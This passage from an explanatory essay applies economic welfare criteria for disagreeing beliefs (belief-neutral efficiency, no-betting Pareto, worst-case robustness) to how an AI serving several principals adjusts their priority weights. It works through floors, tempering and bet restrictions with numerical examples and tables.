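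Whether the cake bet passes the test depends on the alternative. It passes when compared with the race. If red and green were equally likely, and Alice and Bob were equally likely to finish first, each would expect 15 from the bet and 13.5 from the race. The test also doesn't rank half each above the bet, since both of them prefer the bet.

Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014), in *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, judge each arrangement under every mixture of people's beliefs, rather than under each person's own. Here the mixtures cover every chance of red from 10% to 90%. One arrangement is *belief-neutral superior* to another if it is better under all of them. With equal weight on Alice and Bob, giving them half each is superior to the bet, and the bet is superior to the race.

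Their example resembles the race. Two economists bet $100 on what is inside a pillow and have to cut it open to find out. The winner pays $50 for a new pillow. Each is 90% sure of winning and so expects to gain $35, but together they are certain to lose $50.

A second version of the criterion does not require equal weights. Under Alice's beliefs, the bet gives her 27 and Bob 3. The robot could instead give her the whole cake with 70% probability and otherwise cut it in half, which would still give her 27 but give Bob 6. A similar improvement exists under every mixture of their beliefs, so the bet is inefficient by Brunnermeier and colleagues' criterion.

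The two groups disagree about which beliefs to consider. Gilboa and colleagues allow any belief, because if some people are wrong, they may all be wrong. Brunnermeier and colleagues use mixtures of people's beliefs because they are looking for losses caused by disagreement, not for mistakes that everyone shares. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) builds on their work and studies which belief a planner should choose when the planner worries that everybody's model is wrong.

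In *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, Blume and colleagues judge a rule by how badly off the worst-off person could be across a range of possible beliefs and true probabilities. If the true chance of red could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, someone might get an expected utility of only 3 from the bet, while an equal split guarantees each person 20.

They also prove that if equally patient people divide a bounded supply in a way that is optimal by the true probabilities, everyone's consumption stays above some positive level. An agreement that lets one principal's bread shrink towards nothing therefore cannot be optimal by the true probabilities, whatever they are. But the better alternative depends on those probabilities. Suppose two people with logarithmic utility put the chance of rain at 60% and 40% and bet accordingly. An equal split would be better for both only if the true chance is between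 about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the more accurate person does better with the bet.

### How much restrictions can be worth

Blume and colleagues simulated an economy in which two people's incomes varied at random between one third and two thirds of a fixed total. Both had a relative risk aversion of 2 and a discount factor of 0.96, and each could believe that the chance of either income pattern was anywhere from 45% to 55%. When one person knew that the true chance was 50% and the other believed it was 55%, the mistake harmed the second person as much as a permanent 6.45% cut in consumption would. Most of the loss came from the steady decline in that person's consumption rather than from its fluctuations.

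The table shows how much three restrictions help the worst-off person in the worst case, compared with a complete market. It gives each gain as the equivalent permanent increase in consumption.

| Restriction | If the true chance is 50% | If it can be 45% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| People can trade only a risk-free bond | 6.4% | 22.1% |
| Nobody can owe more than two years' average income | 2.7% | 20.0% |
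| A tax on trading | 2.9% | 13.9% |

The best borrowing limit was much tighter, at 36% of a year's average income. People with correct beliefs would borrow 33% just to smooth their incomes, so this limit leaves almost no room for betting. But if everyone's beliefs were within a percentage point of the truth, the complete market would do better than the bond alone.

These gains come from judging each rule by its worst case. When the true chance was 50%, allowing only a bond left one person better off and the other worse off for more than half of the possible pairs of beliefs. The model also assumes that restrictions don't affect what the economy can produce, which Blume and colleagues consider its main limitation.

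### Objections to restricting bets

In *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, Duffie (2014) asks why society should stop two investors from betting if both know they merely disagree and nobody else is harmed. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that their criterion is paternalistic. They limit it to cases where a planner is sure some beliefs are distorted, and recommend leaving a market alone if the verdict depends on whose belief one uses.

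Gilboa and colleagues think restrictions are most justified when institutions manage other people's money. Even if people may gamble their own savings on an unusual forecast, it doesn't follow that a pension fund may do the same with its members' savings. A government that signs an agreement about a shared AI is in a similar position, because its citizens would bear any loss and many of them may not share its forecast.

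Restrictions can also prevent useful trades. Brunnermeier and colleagues show that when people face large risks and disagree only slightly, the benefits of spreading risk through trade outweigh the harm from betting. The prospect of winning bets can encourage people to pay for information that benefits everyone.

The loss of insurance is a weaker objection for an AI than for a market. Suppose Bob has a farm that fails in dry years. An AI with fixed priority weights would still send him extra bread in those years, because each loaf would be worth more to him. The AI can insure the principals without letting them bet, whereas people in a market often need the same securities for both.

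That overlap makes it hard for a regulator to tell a bet from a *hedge*, a trade that reduces a risk someone already faces. Duffie lists this among the main obstacles to regulation. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), summarising the argument, notes that if dealers or regulators had to work out each customer's motives, trading would slow down and people would find it harder to manage their risks. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* describes another difficulty. It sets out three conditions for a regulator:

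- never object to a trade between people with identical beliefs;
- never object to a combination of unrelated trades of that kind;
- never object to one of two unrelated trades after accepting them together.

The only policy that meets all three, and does not block beneficial trade, is to allow everything.

In Critch's model, the principals' beliefs and utilities are part of the agreement. A designer could compare what the AI would do under the agreement with what it would do if everyone shared a belief, and treat any difference as a bet. This would fail if principals lied, for example if Alice pretended to need more cake whenever it was red. The no-betting test also has a loophole, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. If someone adds an imaginary state in which a deal brings everyone eternal bliss, the deal passes, because a shared belief in that state would make everyone want it. Gilboa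 and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

### Floors, slower shifts and fewer bets

An agreement could limit the bets without requiring anyone to judge each one. Suppose an AI divides a fixed supply of bread between Anna, who is right that the chance of rain is 0.6, and Bruno, who believes it is 0.5. They start with equal weights and have logarithmic utility, so each person's share of the bread equals their share of the weight. A *floor* of 10% keeps both shares between 10% and 90%. *Tempering* raises the likelihood ratio to a power below 1, here ½, before the AI applies it to the weights.

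The second and third columns below show the fixed share of bread that Anna, given her beliefs, would consider as good as each rule. Bruno's figures, given his beliefs, are nearly the same. The last three columns show what Bruno actually gets in typical weather.

| Rule | Worth to Anna on day 100 | Worth to Anna in the long run | Bruno on day 100 | Bruno on day 500 | Bruno in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
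| Full shifting | 70% | 100% | 12% | 0.004% | 0 |
| Floor of 10% | 69% | 90% | 12% | 10% | 10% |
| Power of ½ | 67% | 100% | 27% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Fixed weights | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The floor prevents extinction, but each of them expects to give up a tenth of the bread in the long run because of it. They expect to give up nothing in the long run under tempering, but it only delays extinction. With a power of ½, Bruno's share takes about 460 days to fall to 1%, instead of 230. Blume and colleagues found the same contrast in markets, where a borrowing limit caps how much people can lose and a tax on trading only slows their losses.

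An example from Brunnermeier and colleagues suggests a reason to require a floor even if no principal asks for one. Motorists may agree on the average accident rate while each is sure that accidents happen to other people. None would choose to wear a seat belt, but making everyone wear one raises total welfare according to every motorist's beliefs, provided the belt costs less than the average damage it prevents. Principals may likewise agree that one of them will lose nearly all priority, while each expects it to be someone else.

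A minimum weight does not always guarantee a principal a useful share. Bob, for example, would need a minimum weight above one third to be sure of half a cake. For indivisible choices, it may be better to guarantee each principal a minimum benefit instead.

The agreement must also specify whether the AI keeps counting Bruno's losses while he is at the floor. If it does, he may need years of success before his share rises again. If it doesn't, he can recover quickly. If the true chance of rain changed to 0.5, his share would typically match Anna's in about 110 days. But he would also benefit from every lucky run. By a rough calculation, his average share in the original climate would be about a quarter rather than 10%, so this kind of floor takes more of the share from whoever is right.

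A third possibility is to adjust the weights only for forecasts on questions that matter for decisions. One workable definition is that a question matters if its answer could change what the AI would do with fixed weights. The AI could still use a barometer to predict rain, but it would score the principals only on their forecasts of rain. No one would lose priority because of forecasts about trivia or the noise in a camera's sensor. The restriction would also rule out the cake bet, so Alice and Bob would each expect 20 instead of 27. But if rain affects the AI's decisions, Bruno loses his weight as fast as before. The restriction keeps a principal from losing all priority only if the principals' lasting disagreements are about things that don't matter.

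An AI can also separate a principal's forecasts from their interests. Gilboa and colleagues describe a 2004 result by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, which shows that a society can maximise an average of people's utilities, using an average of their beliefs, if it respects unanimity only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. An AI built this way would update one combined forecast by Bayes' rule and keep the priority weights fixed. Bruno's need for bread would still count even as his opinion about rain gradually stopped counting. However, the AI would refuse every pure bet, however much both principals wanted it.

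Given their beliefs, the principals would each expect to gain from some deal that breaks any one of these limits, so they might try to get round them. Bruno could promise Anna part of his guaranteed bread in a private bet, so a floor protects him only if he cannot pledge that bread to someone else.

### Will the loser keep to the agreement?

Suppose that, under full shifting, Bruno is down to 1% of the weight. If he still believes that the chance of rain is 0.5, he will blame bad luck and expect to regain equal weight in about 225 days. The inaccurate trader in Blume and colleagues' simulation also still expects to prosper after 50 periods of losses. If Bruno now accepts that the chance is 0.6, he expects his share to keep halving about every 34 days. Losing principals therefore have more reason to leave the agreement if they learn from their losses than if they keep expecting to recover.

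A floor can remove that reason. Suppose Bruno could leave at any time and do as well on his own as he would with 15% of the bread. With a floor of 15%, he gains nothing by leaving, whatever he now believes about the weather. Anna may also lose very little from the floor. If Bruno would break any promise to accept less, she could not have collected the extra bread anyway, and his departure might damage the AI or start a race. The lenders in Tsyrennikov's model limit their loans for a similar reason.

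The winner may be tempted to break the agreement too. Once Anna has 85% of the bread, she could gain the rest by taking control of the AI and removing the floor. Bruno's guarantee therefore depends on arrangements that stop either of them from changing the AI's policy without the other's consent. Critch and Russell leave to future work the case in which principals keep some control over the AI.
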